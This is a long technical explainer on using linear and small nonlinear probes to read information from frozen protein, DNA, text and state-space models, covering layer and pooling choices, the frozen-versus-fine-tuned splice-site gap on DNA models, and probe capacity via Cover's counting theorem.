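# What Linear and Small Nonlinear Probes Reveal About Frozen Sequence Models

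## What is a probe, and what is it meant to reveal?

A probe is a small supervised model that researchers train to predict a known property of an input from the internal vectors of a larger, already trained model, whose weights stay fixed. The property might be a word's part of speech in a language model, or the local shape of the folded chain in a protein model. When the probe predicts well on inputs outside its training data, researchers usually infer that the vectors hold information about the property. Belinkov (2022), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls the basic idea simple and then reviews many ways this inference can fail.

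Researchers use probes because the values inside a neural network are unlabeled. Training adjusts millions or billions of weights until the network does its task, and nobody writes in a rule for nouns or protein helices. The intermediate results are long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. A probe relates those numbers to one property at a time, which a researcher has to choose beforehand.

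### From tokens to vectors

A sequence model first splits its input into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. Tokens are words or pieces of words in text, usually single amino acids in proteins, and single nucleotides or short runs of them in DNA. The model looks up a starting vector for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token, mixing in information from other positions. The word "bank" therefore starts with the same vector in every sentence, but after a few layers its vector differs between a sentence about rivers and one about loans. *Frozen but Not Always Accessible* (Datta, Shatabda and Rahman, 2026) denotes a layer's output for a sequence x of T tokens as H(x) = (h₁, …, h_T), where each h is a list of d numbers. These vectors are the model's representation of x at that layer.

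The weights that produce them come from pretraining, in which the model fills in missing parts of raw sequences. There are two common ways to set this up. In masked-token training, the procedure that *DNA Language Models* (2026) describes picks a random set M of positions, replaces 80% of the tokens there with a special mask symbol and 10% with random tokens, and leaves the last 10% alone. The model then assigns a probability to every possible token at each chosen position. Training lowers the average negative log-probability of the true tokens:

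loss = −(1/|M|) · Σ log p(tᵢ | masked sequence), summed over the positions i in M

Protein models of this kind typically hide about 15% of the amino acids, according to *Integrating Protein Language Models with Multimodal Embeddings to Accelerate Function Prediction*. The alternative is next-token training, where the model predicts each token from the earlier ones only. The probability of a whole sequence is then a product, which *ProtGPT2 is a deep unsupervised language model for protein design* uses as its starting point:

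p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

Neither masked-token nor next-token training needs human annotation, because the tokens to be predicted come from the sequence itself. An important difference for probing is that a masked-token model computes each vector using context from both sides, while a next-token model uses only context from the left.

Freezing a model means that its weights get no further updates. Datta and colleagues, for example, ran five DNA models with gradients switched off and trained only the classifiers on top. *A General Multimodal Probing Framework for Data Fusion and Prediction* (2026), which applies probes to language models that have processed hospital records, explains that when the model's weights are fixed, supervision can enter only through the probe. Fine-tuning continues to train the model's own weights on the new task, so a probe trained afterward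 describes the changed model rather than the pretrained one. In *Task- and dataset-specific information in protein language models*, Joeres, Senatorov and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a protein model on six tasks. Probe scores on those tasks then generally rose all the way to the last layer, which they had not done before, and the layers became worse at predicting hidden amino acids.

### Models of proteins and DNA

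A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in twenty standard kinds. Biologists call each amino acid in the chain a residue. The chain folds, and short stretches of it tend to form a spiral (a helix) or an extended strand. This local pattern is the protein's secondary structure. Two residues are in contact when folding brings them close together in space, however far apart they are along the chain. A protein family is a group of proteins with a common evolutionary ancestor and, usually, similar sequences and shapes.

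DNA is a string of nucleotides, each of which is A, C, G or T. A promoter is a region near the start of a gene where the cell begins to copy the gene into RNA. A splice site is a boundary where the cell cuts a stretch out of that RNA before using it. The clues to a promoter can be spread over a wide region, while a splice site sits at one exact position.

Language models for such sequences followed soon after those for text. *Learning protein sequence embeddings using information from structure* (2019) pretrained a recurrent network on Pfam, a database of protein families, and froze it for later use, then a new approach for biological sequences. ESM-1 appeared the same year. Joeres and colleagues describe it as the first protein language model built on the transformer, the architecture behind most current text models. They tested five models from its successor, ESM-2, a family of masked-token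 models, ranging from 8 million to 3 billion weights. ProGen2 and ProtGPT2 are next-token models. For DNA, Veiner and Supek (2026), in *The DNA dialect*, count DNABERT, pretrained on the human reference genome, among the earliest models. They also list versions of the recent Evo 2 with up to 40 billion weights and an input window of a million nucleotides. Among the main DNA models, *Pruning DNA Sequence* (2026) lists DNABERT, DNABERT-2 and Nucleotide Transformer as predicting masked tokens, and HyenaDNA, Evo and Evo 2 as predicting the next token.

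### One protein, from sequence to label

The standard linear probe goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. It maps a vector h to a probability for each class:

softmax(Ah + b)

A is a table of weights with one row per class, and b holds one constant per class. The score s for a class is the sum of h's coordinates, weighted by that class's row of A, plus its constant. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum, which gives class k the probability exp(sₖ) / Σ exp(sⱼ). Training adjusts A and b to make the true labels as probable as possible. As Alain and Bengio point out, this problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a suboptimal solution.

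For a protein of 200 residues, each of the 33 layers in the 650-million-weight version of ESM-2 produces 200 vectors of 1,280 numbers, one vector per residue. A probe can use each vector to predict the residue's secondary structure as helix, strand or neither. Joeres and colleagues obtained the correct labels by running DSSP, a program that assigns secondary structure from a protein's known three-dimensional shape. With three classes, A has 3 × 1,280 entries and b has three, so the probe has 3,843 numbers to learn. Given the vector for residue 57, it might return 0.82 for helix, 0.05 for strand and 0.13 for neither, and so predict helix. Each layer has its own probe, which applies the same A and b to every residue in every protein.

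With its best layer, this model reached a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.780 on proteins outside the training set, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score is probably slightly too high, because Joeres and colleagues chose the best layer using the same proteins they used to report the score. It is still far above chance, even though the model's pretraining included no structural labels.

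### Present, accessible, used

Researchers have drawn at least three different conclusions from a score like 0.780, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the information is *present*, meaning that some function, however complicated, could recover the property from the vectors. The raw amino acid sequence also meets this condition, to whatever extent it determines the fold. A layer cannot add information about the label, since it computes everything from the input. Alain and Bengio make this point with the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which implies here that I(label; representation) ≤ I(label; input), where I is mutual information, the amount of information one variable carries about another. They compare a picture of a lion with a printout of an image file's raw bytes. The printout contains more information, but a person could recognize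 the lion quickly enough to escape only from the picture.

A second conclusion is that the information is *accessible*, meaning that a probe of some stated capacity can recover it. Accessibility can increase from layer to layer, even though the information itself can only stay the same or decrease. In ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs, Alain and Bengio found that the error of linear probes fell from 99% on the raw input to 31% at the last of sixteen blocks. The network had rearranged the information into a form in which weighted sums can separate the classes. Accessibility always depends on the probe, so "accessible to a linear probe" and "accessible to a network with one hidden layer" are separate findings.

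On promoter tasks, Datta and colleagues' probes on frozen DNA models recovered 95 to 100% of the score that fine-tuned models reach. On splice sites, the average was only 60 to 88%. These percentages are rough because many of the fine-tuned scores came from published benchmarks rather than matched runs. Further tests, including probes on earlier layers and single-nucleotide mutations, suggested that some of the local signal was present in the models even where it was not accessible from the final vector for the whole sequence.

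A probe's score cannot establish the strongest conclusion, that the model *uses* the information, meaning that the information affects the model's output. The vectors may carry what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls leftover information from earlier processing, which no later layer uses. Belinkov recounts that some early work did infer use from linear probes. The inference is somewhat plausible because the next layer also begins by taking weighted sums of the same coordinates, but those sums may give the relevant coordinates no weight. To test for use, a researcher has to change the vectors and see whether the output changes.

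### Understanding a model and ranking models

Probes serve two purposes that are easy to confuse. One is to find out what information a single model's layers hold, and where. The other is to rank models by how much information the same kind of probe can extract from each. *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition* (2026), for instance, compares the frozen vectors of five DNA models on 57 datasets.

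When probes are used to rank models, a probe that computes part of the answer itself does little harm, as long as it computes the same part for every model. Belinkov cites a few studies in which more complex probes raised the scores but left the models in roughly the same order. When the goal is to understand a model, anything the probe computes itself is mistakenly attributed to the model.

But ranking models by their probe scores has problems too. Joeres and colleagues tested 186 combinations of protein model and task, and the last layer was the best one for a linear probe in only about 21% of them. A ranking that uses every model's last layer therefore partly favors models whose last layer happens to be close to their best. Even at their best layers, models can differ for reasons that have little to do with what they have learned about proteins in general. ProGen2-medium scored 0.588 on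 three-class secondary structure, while the similarly sized ESM-2 scored 0.780. This is probably partly because ProGen2, as a next-token model, computes each residue's vector without the residues that come after it, which help determine the local shape.

### Where probing came from, and the question it left open

Belinkov traces the method to two studies from 2015, one by Köhn and one by Gupta and colleagues, which trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Alain and Bengio named these classifiers probes in 2016 and compared them to thermometers that take readings throughout a network without affecting it. Some layers of their image models had a few million features, so they warned that a probe trained on those layers might overfit. If it could fit even random labels, its measurements would be meaningless.

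In the same year, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) applied the approach to sentence vectors in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*. They tested whether a classifier could recover a sentence's length, the words in it and their order. By 2019, many similar studies had probed language models for syntax, meaning and other properties. *BERTology Meets Biology* (2020) applied the method to proteins, feeding each residue's vector from each layer to a linear classifier for secondary structure and binding sites.

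A result from Adi and colleagues shows why such scores shouldn't be taken at face value. In their word-order task, a classifier received a sentence vector and the vectors of two words from the sentence, and had to say which word came first. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The classifier reached 91% with sentence vectors from a recurrent network, but it still reached 70% when the sentence vectors were plain averages of the word vectors, which don't depend on word order. Adi and colleagues suggested that this was because some words tend to come before others in English. With 150,000 training sentences, a classifier can learn from the two word vectors alone that "the" usually precedes "dog". The recurrent network's 91% should therefore be compared with a baseline nearer 70% than 50%.

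A probe's success can come from information in the representation or from what the probe itself has learned. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) calls separating the two the attribution problem, which is hard to settle because both affect a single score. In the case of the averages, the vectors supplied the identities of the words and the probe supplied the knowledge of English. Barez and colleagues would say that word order was computable from the vectors without being encoded in them. *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* (2026) concludes that learned probes remain useful if their results are understood to reflect the fitted probe as well as the vectors.

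Researchers disagree about how to choose and check a probe. The hospital-records study kept its probe linear so that the signal could be attributed to the frozen model. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed checking a probe against tasks with random labels. A year later, Pimentel and colleagues argued nearly the opposite, that anyone who wants the best estimate of the information in a representation should use the most complex probe.

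## How is a probe attached to a frozen model, and what does a failed probe show?

The dispute over simple and powerful probes concerns the last step of probing. Before fitting a probe, a researcher has to pick a layer, pick one or more of its vectors and turn them into an input of fixed size. A bad choice at any of these steps can lower the score as much as a weak probe can. A probe's failure may therefore come from any part of the procedure, and attributing it to the frozen model takes further evidence.

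### Picking a layer

A probe on the final layer, the obvious default, often does worse than one on an earlier layer. The final layer's vectors feed directly into token prediction, and pretraining shapes them for that purpose. *Nucleotide Transformer*, which introduced the DNA model of the same name, reports that the final layer never gave the best probe score. On a task that sorts enhancers (stretches of DNA that raise a gene's activity) into types, the scores of the best and worst layers differed by as much as 38% in relative terms. For text models, *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) cites a comparison across 32 text-embedding tasks in which intermediate layers often beat the final one. Careful researchers therefore report scores for all layers or use validation data to choose one.

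A peak in such a layer-by-layer curve shows where a property is easiest to read from one layer alone, but it does not establish that the model keeps the property there. In *Representative vs. Load-bearing Layers*, Cho, Kim and Kim measured how far 8,008 single-letter variants from ClinVar, a public database of genetic variants and their medical significance, each moved the vector at the altered token in each layer. In both Nucleotide Transformer v2 and Evo 2, the layer whose measurement best separated the variants was not the layer on which a classifier using all layers depended most.

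### Picking and combining vectors

If the property belongs to one token, as secondary structure belongs to one residue, the probe takes that token's vector. For a property of a pair, such as whether two residues are in contact, it takes both vectors, often joined end to end. The effect of a mutation calls for a comparison between two versions of a sequence. Datta and colleagues run the frozen model on the reference sequence and again on the altered one, reduce each result to a single vector e, and give the probe four blocks of numbers:

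φ = [e_ref, e_alt, e_alt − e_ref, |e_alt − e_ref|]

Giving a linear probe the plain difference between e_ref and e_alt doesn't let it learn any new rules, since any weighted sum of the difference is already a weighted sum of e_ref and e_alt. Adding the absolute difference does, because the probe can then respond to the size of a change regardless of its direction.

Many properties belong to a whole sequence, and then the researcher needs a rule that turns T token vectors into one. This is pooling, and three versions are common:

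mean: e = (1/T) · Σ hᵢ

max: e[k] = the largest hᵢ[k] over all tokens i, taken separately for each coordinate k

attention: e = Σ αᵢhᵢ, with αᵢ = exp(q · hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · hⱼ)

All three skip the padding tokens that fill up short sequences. In attention pooling, q is a vector of the same length as h, and the researcher trains it together with the probe. Tokens whose vectors align with q get more weight. If q is zero, every token gets the same weight and the result is the mean. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) gives a more general form, which first passes each token vector through a small MLP and then adds up several heads, each with its own q and its own output weights v:

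score = Σₕ Σᵢ αₕᵢ (vₕ · yᵢ), where yᵢ = MLP(hᵢ) and αₕᵢ = exp(qₕ · yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(qₕ · yⱼ)

Instead of pooling, a researcher can read the vector of one token that represents the sequence. Many masked-token models place a special summary token at the start. In a next-token model, only the last token has the whole sequence as context, but as the medical question-answering paper points out, nothing in pretraining makes its vector a summary. One workaround is PromptEOL, in which the researcher puts the sentence inside a prompt to give its meaning in one word, then reads the vector at the end of the prompt. The prompt changes the vector without changing the frozen weights, so the wording around the input is part of what the probe tests.

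Plain averaging works surprisingly well on DNA models. *Benchmarking DNA foundation models for genomic and genetic tasks* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared the mean, the maximum and the summary token on 52 two-class datasets, using AUC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. Depending on the model, the mean was significantly better than both alternatives on 35 to 42 of the datasets. For HyenaDNA on the promoters of one bacterium, switching from the summary token to the mean raised the AUC from 0.689 to 0.864. Average AUCs for the five models ranged from 0.708 to 0.799 with summary tokens but only from 0.795 to 0.822 with means, so much of the apparent difference between the models had come from the quality of their summary tokens.

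Probes also transfer badly from one reading position to another. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted a direction on the last token of a text, then applied it to every token and kept the highest score. This did worse than reading the last token in every case. The direction had been fitted only on the last token, so the result is not evidence against max pooling in general. On sentiment, directions fitted and scored on averaged vectors had an AUC 0.006 to 0.015 higher than the last token, but the difference was not significant.

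### How averaging can hide a local signal

Suppose a sequence has 500 tokens and one coordinate of the token vectors responds to splice sites. In most tokens this coordinate varies randomly around 0, with a standard deviation of 1, but at a splice site two tokens have values around 5. If half the sequences contain a site, a probe that reads one of those two tokens and uses a threshold of 2.5 classifies about 99% of the sequences correctly.

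Mean pooling adds 2 × 5 = 10 to the total and divides by 500, so the site raises the average by only 0.02. The random variation also shrinks, but only by a factor of √500, to about 0.045. The signal therefore falls from five standard deviations above the noise to less than half of one, and the best threshold is right about 59% of the time. If this coordinate is the only clue, no probe of any size can separate the averages for sequences with and without a site, because they overlap almost completely. Pooling destroyed most of the information about the site that was present in the token vectors.

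Max pooling would do well here. The largest of 500 random values is usually around 3, so a threshold of 4 is right about 98% of the time. If the site's value were 3 instead of 5, though, the largest noise value would usually match it. Attention pooling with a q of 1 on this coordinate gives each of the two tokens a weight of about e⁵ ≈ 148, against about 1 for each of the others. Together the two tokens receive roughly 37% of the total weight, compared with 0.4% under mean pooling.

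Averaging strengthens evidence that is spread across many tokens. If all 500 tokens shift by 0.2 standard deviations, a threshold on any single token is right only 54% of the time. The average shifts by 4.5 of its own standard deviations, so a threshold on it is right about 99% of the time. Promoters are probably closer to this case because their clues are scattered, which may be why the mean does so well on them.

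In real models, unlike in the example, layers mix information between positions, so a splice site may leave traces in many vectors, and neighboring tokens do not vary independently. Dilution is less of a problem for mutations because the reference and altered sequences share nearly all their tokens, so much of the unrelated variation cancels in the difference e_alt − e_ref.

### Standardizing, fitting, selecting, testing

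The coordinates of the pooled vectors can differ widely in scale, which slows training and makes penalties on large weights fall unevenly. Researchers therefore standardize each coordinate:

z = (e − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the coordinate's mean and standard deviation over the training sequences alone. Computing them on all the data would leak information about the test set into the probe. Standardizing would not make the splice site in the example easier to detect, because it enlarges the shift of 0.02 and the noise around it by the same factor.

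The researcher then fits every candidate combination of layer, pooling and probe on the training data, chooses the one with the best validation score, and runs only that one on the test set, once. Choosing by test score instead inflates the result. If twelve combinations are equally good and their test scores vary independently with a standard deviation of one point, the best score will be on average 1.6 points above the true level. The inflation grows with the number of combinations tried, so it does not cancel out when researchers compare models with different numbers of readouts.

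### Five frozen DNA models

Datta and colleagues applied this procedure to five models: HyenaDNA (436,000 weights), Omni-DNA (116 million), DNABERT-2 (117 million), Nucleotide Transformer (500 million) and GENERATOR-v2 (1.2 billion). They trained three probes on the final layer's vectors: logistic regression, a support vector machine with a nonlinear kernel, and an MLP with hidden layers of 512 and 256 units.

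On promoters, probes recovered 98% of the fine-tuned score for HyenaDNA, 95% for Nucleotide Transformer, 100% for GENERATOR-v2 and 98% for Omni-DNA. On splice sites, they recovered an average of 60%, 80%, 88% and 72% for the same models, in the same order. The hardest task was the combined one, which sorts sequences into donor sites (where a removed stretch begins), acceptor sites (where it ends) and neither, and on which probes recovered 46% to 79%.

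These percentages rest partly on fine-tuned scores from other papers and are not adjusted for chance. On a task with three equally common classes, a probe that guessed at random would still "recover" about a third of a near-perfect score. Some entries also look wrong. HyenaDNA's acceptor score is 0.475 in the main results but 0.736 in a later comparison of readouts, and the higher figure would raise its splice average from 60% to about 69%. Nucleotide Transformer's frozen score for open chromatin, 90.61, is the same as the number given for a different task and is ten points higher than the fine-tuned score. None of these corrections would bring the percentages for splice sites close to those for promoters.

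Datta and colleagues tested whether pooling was to blame by comparing five readouts: the mean, the maximum, the summary or last token, the average of the k longest token vectors, and a weighted average in which longer vectors count for more. Readouts other than the mean won on 13 of 18 tasks for HyenaDNA and 14 of 18 for Nucleotide Transformer, but on only 2 for GENERATOR-v2. The first two counts are not evidence against averaging, because if all five readouts were equally good, one of the four besides the mean would win about 14 of 18 tasks by chance.

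Datta and colleagues had picked these winners by test score, so they repeated the selection properly for HyenaDNA, with 10% of the training data held out for validation. The promoter score changed only from 0.9329 to 0.9322 and the combined splice score from 0.5243 to 0.5288. The two selection methods chose the same configuration on four of seven tasks. On the combined splice task, the length-weighted average and the plain mean differed by 0.0003.

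From this they conclude that the splice gap is not merely an artifact of mean pooling. The evidence shows only that none of the readouts they tried closes the gap. Their weighted average has no trained q. It gives more weight to long vectors, but the vectors at a splice site may not be long. None of the readouts picks out the token at the candidate site. They acknowledge that token-level or attention-based probes might recover more.

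*Self-supervised learning on millions of primary RNA sequences from 72 vertebrates* provides some evidence from vectors read at the exact site. It introduced SpliceBERT, a model pretrained on RNA before splicing. The stretches that splicing removes usually begin with the letters GT and end with AG, but most GT and AG pairs are not splice sites. The study clustered token vectors from real and false sites without labels and measured how well the clusters matched the truth, from 0 for no match to 1 for a perfect one. SpliceBERT scored 0.31 on both kinds of site. DNABERT, the predecessor of DNABERT-2, scored 0.05 and 0.02, below the 0.08 and 0.06 of a plain encoding of the letters. Clustering therefore barely separated real from false sites in DNABERT's vectors, even without any averaging. A probe might still separate them, because clusters follow the largest differences between vectors and a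 probe can use small ones.

The layer and mutation tests that Datta and colleagues offer as signs of unread splice information are not convincing. In the layer test, they probed several layers of Nucleotide Transformer on the combined splice task. Layer 20 did best, with an F1 score of 0.527 (F1 balances missed cases against false alarms, and 1 is perfect), while the final layer, 24, scored about 0.52. That gap is well within the standard deviation of 0.028 between runs, so it doesn't show that layer 20 is better. The same model reached 0.687 on this task with its summary token, which suggests that the choice of readout mattered much more than the choice of layer.

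In the second test, they changed each nucleotide of a sequence to each of the three alternatives and recorded how far the probe's prediction moved. In both DNABERT-2 and Nucleotide Transformer, it moved 1.24 times as much when the probe read the average of the five longest token vectors as when it read the average of all of them. This is also weak evidence, because an average over five tokens may well be more sensitive to single changes whether or not they matter for splicing, and the size of a movement does not show that its direction is right.

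The mutation results fit the idea that differences between sequences are diluted less. In separating harmful ClinVar variants from harmless ones, DNABERT-2 scored 0.73 with a frozen probe and 0.74 after fine-tuning. On variants that affect gene activity, it scored 0.69 with the frozen probe and 0.72 after fine-tuning. However, HyenaDNA's frozen probe scored only 0.55 on ClinVar, so not every model shows this benefit.

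### The matched comparison

The strongest evidence comes from a smaller experiment on DNABERT-2 alone. Datta and colleagues fine-tuned the model themselves using LoRA, a method that learns a compact correction to a network's weight matrices. The frozen and fine-tuned versions started from the same weights and used the same data splits, preprocessing, sequence length, mean pooling and MLP head, so the main difference was whether the model itself could adapt. The scores below are F1 for promoters and splice sites and MCC for the other two tasks, all multiplied by 100. The H3 task concerns histones, the proteins around which DNA winds.

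| Task | Fine-tuned | Frozen |
|---|---|---|
| All promoters | 97.15 | 94.78 |
| Promoters with a TATA box (a common short motif) | 95.96 | 93.38 |
| All splice sites | 95.27 | 49.57 |
| H3 | 78.95 | 70.99 |
| Enhancers | 54.10 | 59.52 |

The gap between the frozen and fine-tuned models is 2.4 points on promoters and 45.7 on splice sites. The fine-tuned run is also a control that most negative results lack. Noisy labels, a broken metric or a head that cannot represent the answer would have lowered the fine-tuned score too, but it was 95.27. Mean pooling alone doesn't explain the failure either, because the fine-tuned vectors were averaged the same way. Once the layers had adapted, the splice class could still be recovered from the average.

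The score of 49.57 shows only that this MLP, trained on these sequences, did not predict the splice class well from the average of DNABERT-2's final-layer vectors, not that DNABERT-2 contains no information about splice sites. An earlier layer, the vector at the site itself, a trained q, more data or another head might each change the result, as might a different version of the task. When Feng and colleagues asked only whether a sequence contained a donor site, a random forest on the averaged vectors of frozen DNABERT-2 reached an AUC of 0.906. For acceptor sites, the AUC was 0.897. Both were the best results among their five models.

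### Why a fine-tuning gap does not prove the information was there

Fine-tuning trains the network on labeled sequences, and the network can learn to find splice sites from those even if it had no information about them beforehand. The fine-tuned score therefore doesn't show that the frozen model contained information that the probe failed to extract.

*DNA Language Models* reports that fine-tuned DNABERT-2 reached an MCC of 0.850 on a different splice dataset. Two small convolutional networks, which detect short patterns wherever they occur, reached 0.848 and 0.864 without pretraining. Training on labels alone can therefore produce a score in the same range as fine-tuning a pretrained model.

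Pretraining did help DNABERT-2, which reached only 0.555 on the same task without it, but it may have helped by providing a good starting point for training. A network that has already learned to compare neighboring tokens could quickly learn to detect splice sites, even if none of its frozen vectors separated them from other sequences. DNABERT-2 may also depend on pretraining more than most models do, because its tokens are runs of letters of varying length. When the convolutional networks used such tokens instead of single letters, their scores fell to 0.229 and 0.657.

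*Evaluating the representational power of pre-trained DNA language models for regulatory genomics* (Tang, Somia and colleagues, 2025) raises the same problem about earlier evaluations of DNA models. Researchers had updated the weights for each task, so it was unclear what the pretrained representations contained.

The frozen token vectors probably contained the splice-site information anyway, at least in the weakest sense. A model trained to restore hidden letters presumably preserves much of the sequence, and a small network can find splice sites in the sequence. The fine-tuned score does not strengthen this argument. The argument also does not extend to the average of the vectors, which may have lost information that the separate vectors held. The fine-tuned score is not an upper limit on what a frozen representation can give either, since on enhancers the frozen probe beat the fine-tuned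 model by more than five points.

### When a trained readout helps

A better readout can raise a low probe score, and image models show this most clearly. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) tested attention pooling on models that split an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. One of them, MAE, learns by reconstructing hidden patches, which does not require a vector that summarizes the image. A linear probe on its summary token classified 67.7% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Attention pooling with several trained queries raised this to 75.6%, and the published fine-tuned score is 83.6%, so about half of the apparent gap to fine-tuning came from how the probe combined the patches. For DiT, which generates images by removing noise, the score rose from 32.7% to 57.0%. DINOv3, which already produces good whole-image vectors,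 gained only about 0.4 points.

The extra parameters explain little of this. For MAE, a single trained query adds 768 numbers to a classifier that already has about 770,000, and it scored 71.7%, compared with 66.7% for the plain average. A compressed version with several queries reached 70.3% with about 200,000 parameters in total, roughly a quarter of what the linear probe uses. An attention probe is still a different kind of probe, because the weights it gives the vectors depend on the vectors themselves. The categories were therefore accessible to an attention head and less accessible to a linear probe on the summary token. The choice of probe can also reverse a ranking. MAE scores 6.6 points below another model, BYOL, with linear probes, but half a point above it with attention probes.

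A trained readout can also do worse than a plain average. Attention pooling can express every rule that a linear probe on averaged vectors can, since a q of zero gives the mean, yet it performed consistently worse in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026). That study describes each token of a language model's answer by its distances to 600 reference vectors and trains probes to flag harmful answers. Balancing the classes brought the attention probe close to the mean-pooled probe on short answers, but it remained substantially worse on long ones. With ordinary vectors from a single model, the two performed about equally. Where the attention probe did worse, training had failed to find a good rule that the probe could express. The same thing can happen with any large probe, so a second failure with a more flexible probe is only modest further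 evidence that the information is missing.

### State-space models

State-space models add another choice, because they compute two kinds of vector. Instead of letting every token draw on every other through attention, they read from left to right and update a state of fixed size:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜuₜ, yₜ = Cₜhₜ

Here uₜ is the input at step t, hₜ is the state, and yₜ is the basis of the layer's output. The final state depends on the entire sequence, so it looks like a ready-made summary.

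Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, tested this idea on Mamba-130M, a text model of this type. One task, CoLA, is to judge whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. An MLP probe on the raw final state scored an MCC of exactly 0 in all three runs. It labeled all 1,043 validation sentences acceptable, including the 322 that were not. The same kind of probe on the average of the model's outputs scored 0.253. Averaged vectors from RoBERTa, a masked-token model of similar size, gave 0.475.

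Wagh and Singh attribute the failure to the geometry of the states, which point in almost exactly the same direction (average cosine similarity 0.9999) and so give the probe an effectively constant input. This can't fully explain the failure, because a probe on the same final states classified the sentiment of film reviews with 79.0% accuracy in a single run, and a truly constant input would have given about 50%. RoBERTa's summary vectors are nearly as uniform on one benchmark, at 0.9985, and a probe on them still scored 0.265 on CoLA. Standardization may also contribute to the failure. Wagh and Singh's probe rescales each vector by its own mean and spread, which doesn't remove what the vectors for all the sentences have in common. Subtracting the average training vector would remove that shared part and make the small differences easier to use. Wagh and Singh leave such corrections to future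 work.

Pretraining does not always make a property more accessible. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which probes models of brain recordings, the Mamba-based LuMamba and two of the other models scored higher on sleep staging with random weights than with pretrained ones. Small reversals could be due to chance, since two random versions of the same model differ by 0.030 on average.

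On DNA, the averaged outputs of a state-space model work well. Caduceus-Ph had the best overall results on human sequences in the benchmark by Feng and colleagues, and averaging its outputs was the best readout on 37 of the 52 datasets. On splice donors and acceptors, Caduceus-Ph came second to DNABERT-2.

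## How much can a probe learn by itself?

How much of a task a probe can learn by itself depends on its capacity, the range of rules from vectors to labels that it can fit. Capacity depends on the probe's form, the number of coordinates in the representation, the number of labeled examples and the regularization, which is anything in training that limits how closely the probe can fit the labels. People often judge capacity by form and assume that a linear probe has little, but a logistic regression that can't memorize one dataset may memorize every label in another.

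### The usual probes, from weak to strong

The table lists the common probe families in rough order of flexibility. It also gives the number of parameters each one has to fit for a task with three classes and 1,280-dimensional vectors, like the secondary-structure task on ESM-2.

| Probe | What decides the class | Numbers to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Class means | Which class's average training vector is closest | 3,840 |
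| Sparse linear | Weighted sums of 20 selected coordinates | 63, plus the selection |
| Rank-1 linear | One weighted sum of all coordinates, shared by the classes | 1,286 |
| Full linear | A separate weighted sum for each class | 3,843 |
| Kernel machine | Similarity to stored training vectors | At most one per training example for each pair of classes |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 200 units | Weighted sums of 200 nonlinear features | 256,803 |
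| MLP, two hidden layers of 1,000 units | The same, with features built from features | 2,285,003 |
| Attention head, one trained query | A linear probe on a trained weighted average of the tokens | 5,123 |
| Convolutional head, 64 filters | Patterns across 9 neighboring tokens | 737,539 |

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write the probes with one and two hidden layers as

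softmax(W₂ g(W₁h)) and softmax(W₃ g(W₂ g(W₁h)))

where g replaces negative numbers with zero. Without g, the matrices would multiply out to a single matrix and the probe would be linear again. With it, the probe can respond to combinations, such as a label that applies when exactly one of two coordinates is high. No weighted sum can do that.

A kernel machine compares h with the training vectors hᵢ. A common form for two classes is

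score = Σ αᵢyᵢ exp(−γ‖h − hᵢ‖²) + b

where yᵢ is +1 or −1 and training sets the αᵢ. If γ is large, each training vector affects only its immediate surroundings. The machine can then fit any labels at all, provided that no two training vectors coincide and nothing limits the αᵢ.

The number of parameters doesn't reliably indicate a probe's capacity. The class-means probe has almost as many parameters as the full linear probe, but they are averages, so they can't be adjusted to fit a difficult example. The sparse probe has only 63 weights, but it can select its 20 coordinates in more than 10⁴³ ways. Although the attention head is also small, it takes every token vector as input and can learn which ones to use. Attention and convolutional heads can also relate tokens to each other in ways that the frozen model didn't.

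The families aren't strictly ordered either. For a task with 45 part-of-speech tags, a full linear probe on 1,280 coordinates has 57,645 parameters. An MLP with ten hidden units has 13,305, and because it reduces its input to ten numbers, it can't reproduce most of the rules the linear probe can express.

### Cover's count

A linear probe for two classes draws a flat boundary, or hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities* (Cover, 1965) uses a theorem from classical geometry to count the different labelings of a set of points that such a boundary could produce, and extends the count to curved boundaries.

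With two classes, N points have 2^N possible labelings. Suppose that the points are in general position in d dimensions, meaning that no hyperplane passes through more than d of them. The share of labelings that a hyperplane can separate is then

share = 2^(1−N) · Σ C(N−1, k), summed over k from 0 to d

where C(N−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N−1. This is also the probability of getting at most d heads in N−1 tosses of a fair coin. For four points in a plane, it comes to (1 + 3 + 3)/8, so a line can separate 14 of the 16 labelings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions are the labelings that put opposite corners in the same class.

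Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds one point at a time. Take a labeling of the first N points that some hyperplane separates. If one of the separating hyperplanes can pass through the new point, a tiny shift puts the point on either side, and the labeling extends in two ways. Otherwise it extends in only one. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one adjustable weight. So if S(N, w) is the number of separable labelings for a probe with w weights, S(N, w−1) of them extend in two ways, and

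S(N+1, w) = S(N, w) + S(N, w−1)

A single point has two labelings, so S(1, w) = 2 for any w of at least 1. Repeating the step gives S(N, w) = 2 · Σ C(N−1, k), summed over k from 0 to w−1. Orhan counts only hyperplanes through the origin, which have one weight per coordinate. Logistic regression normally adds a constant, so w = d+1. Dividing S(N, d+1) by 2^N gives the share above.

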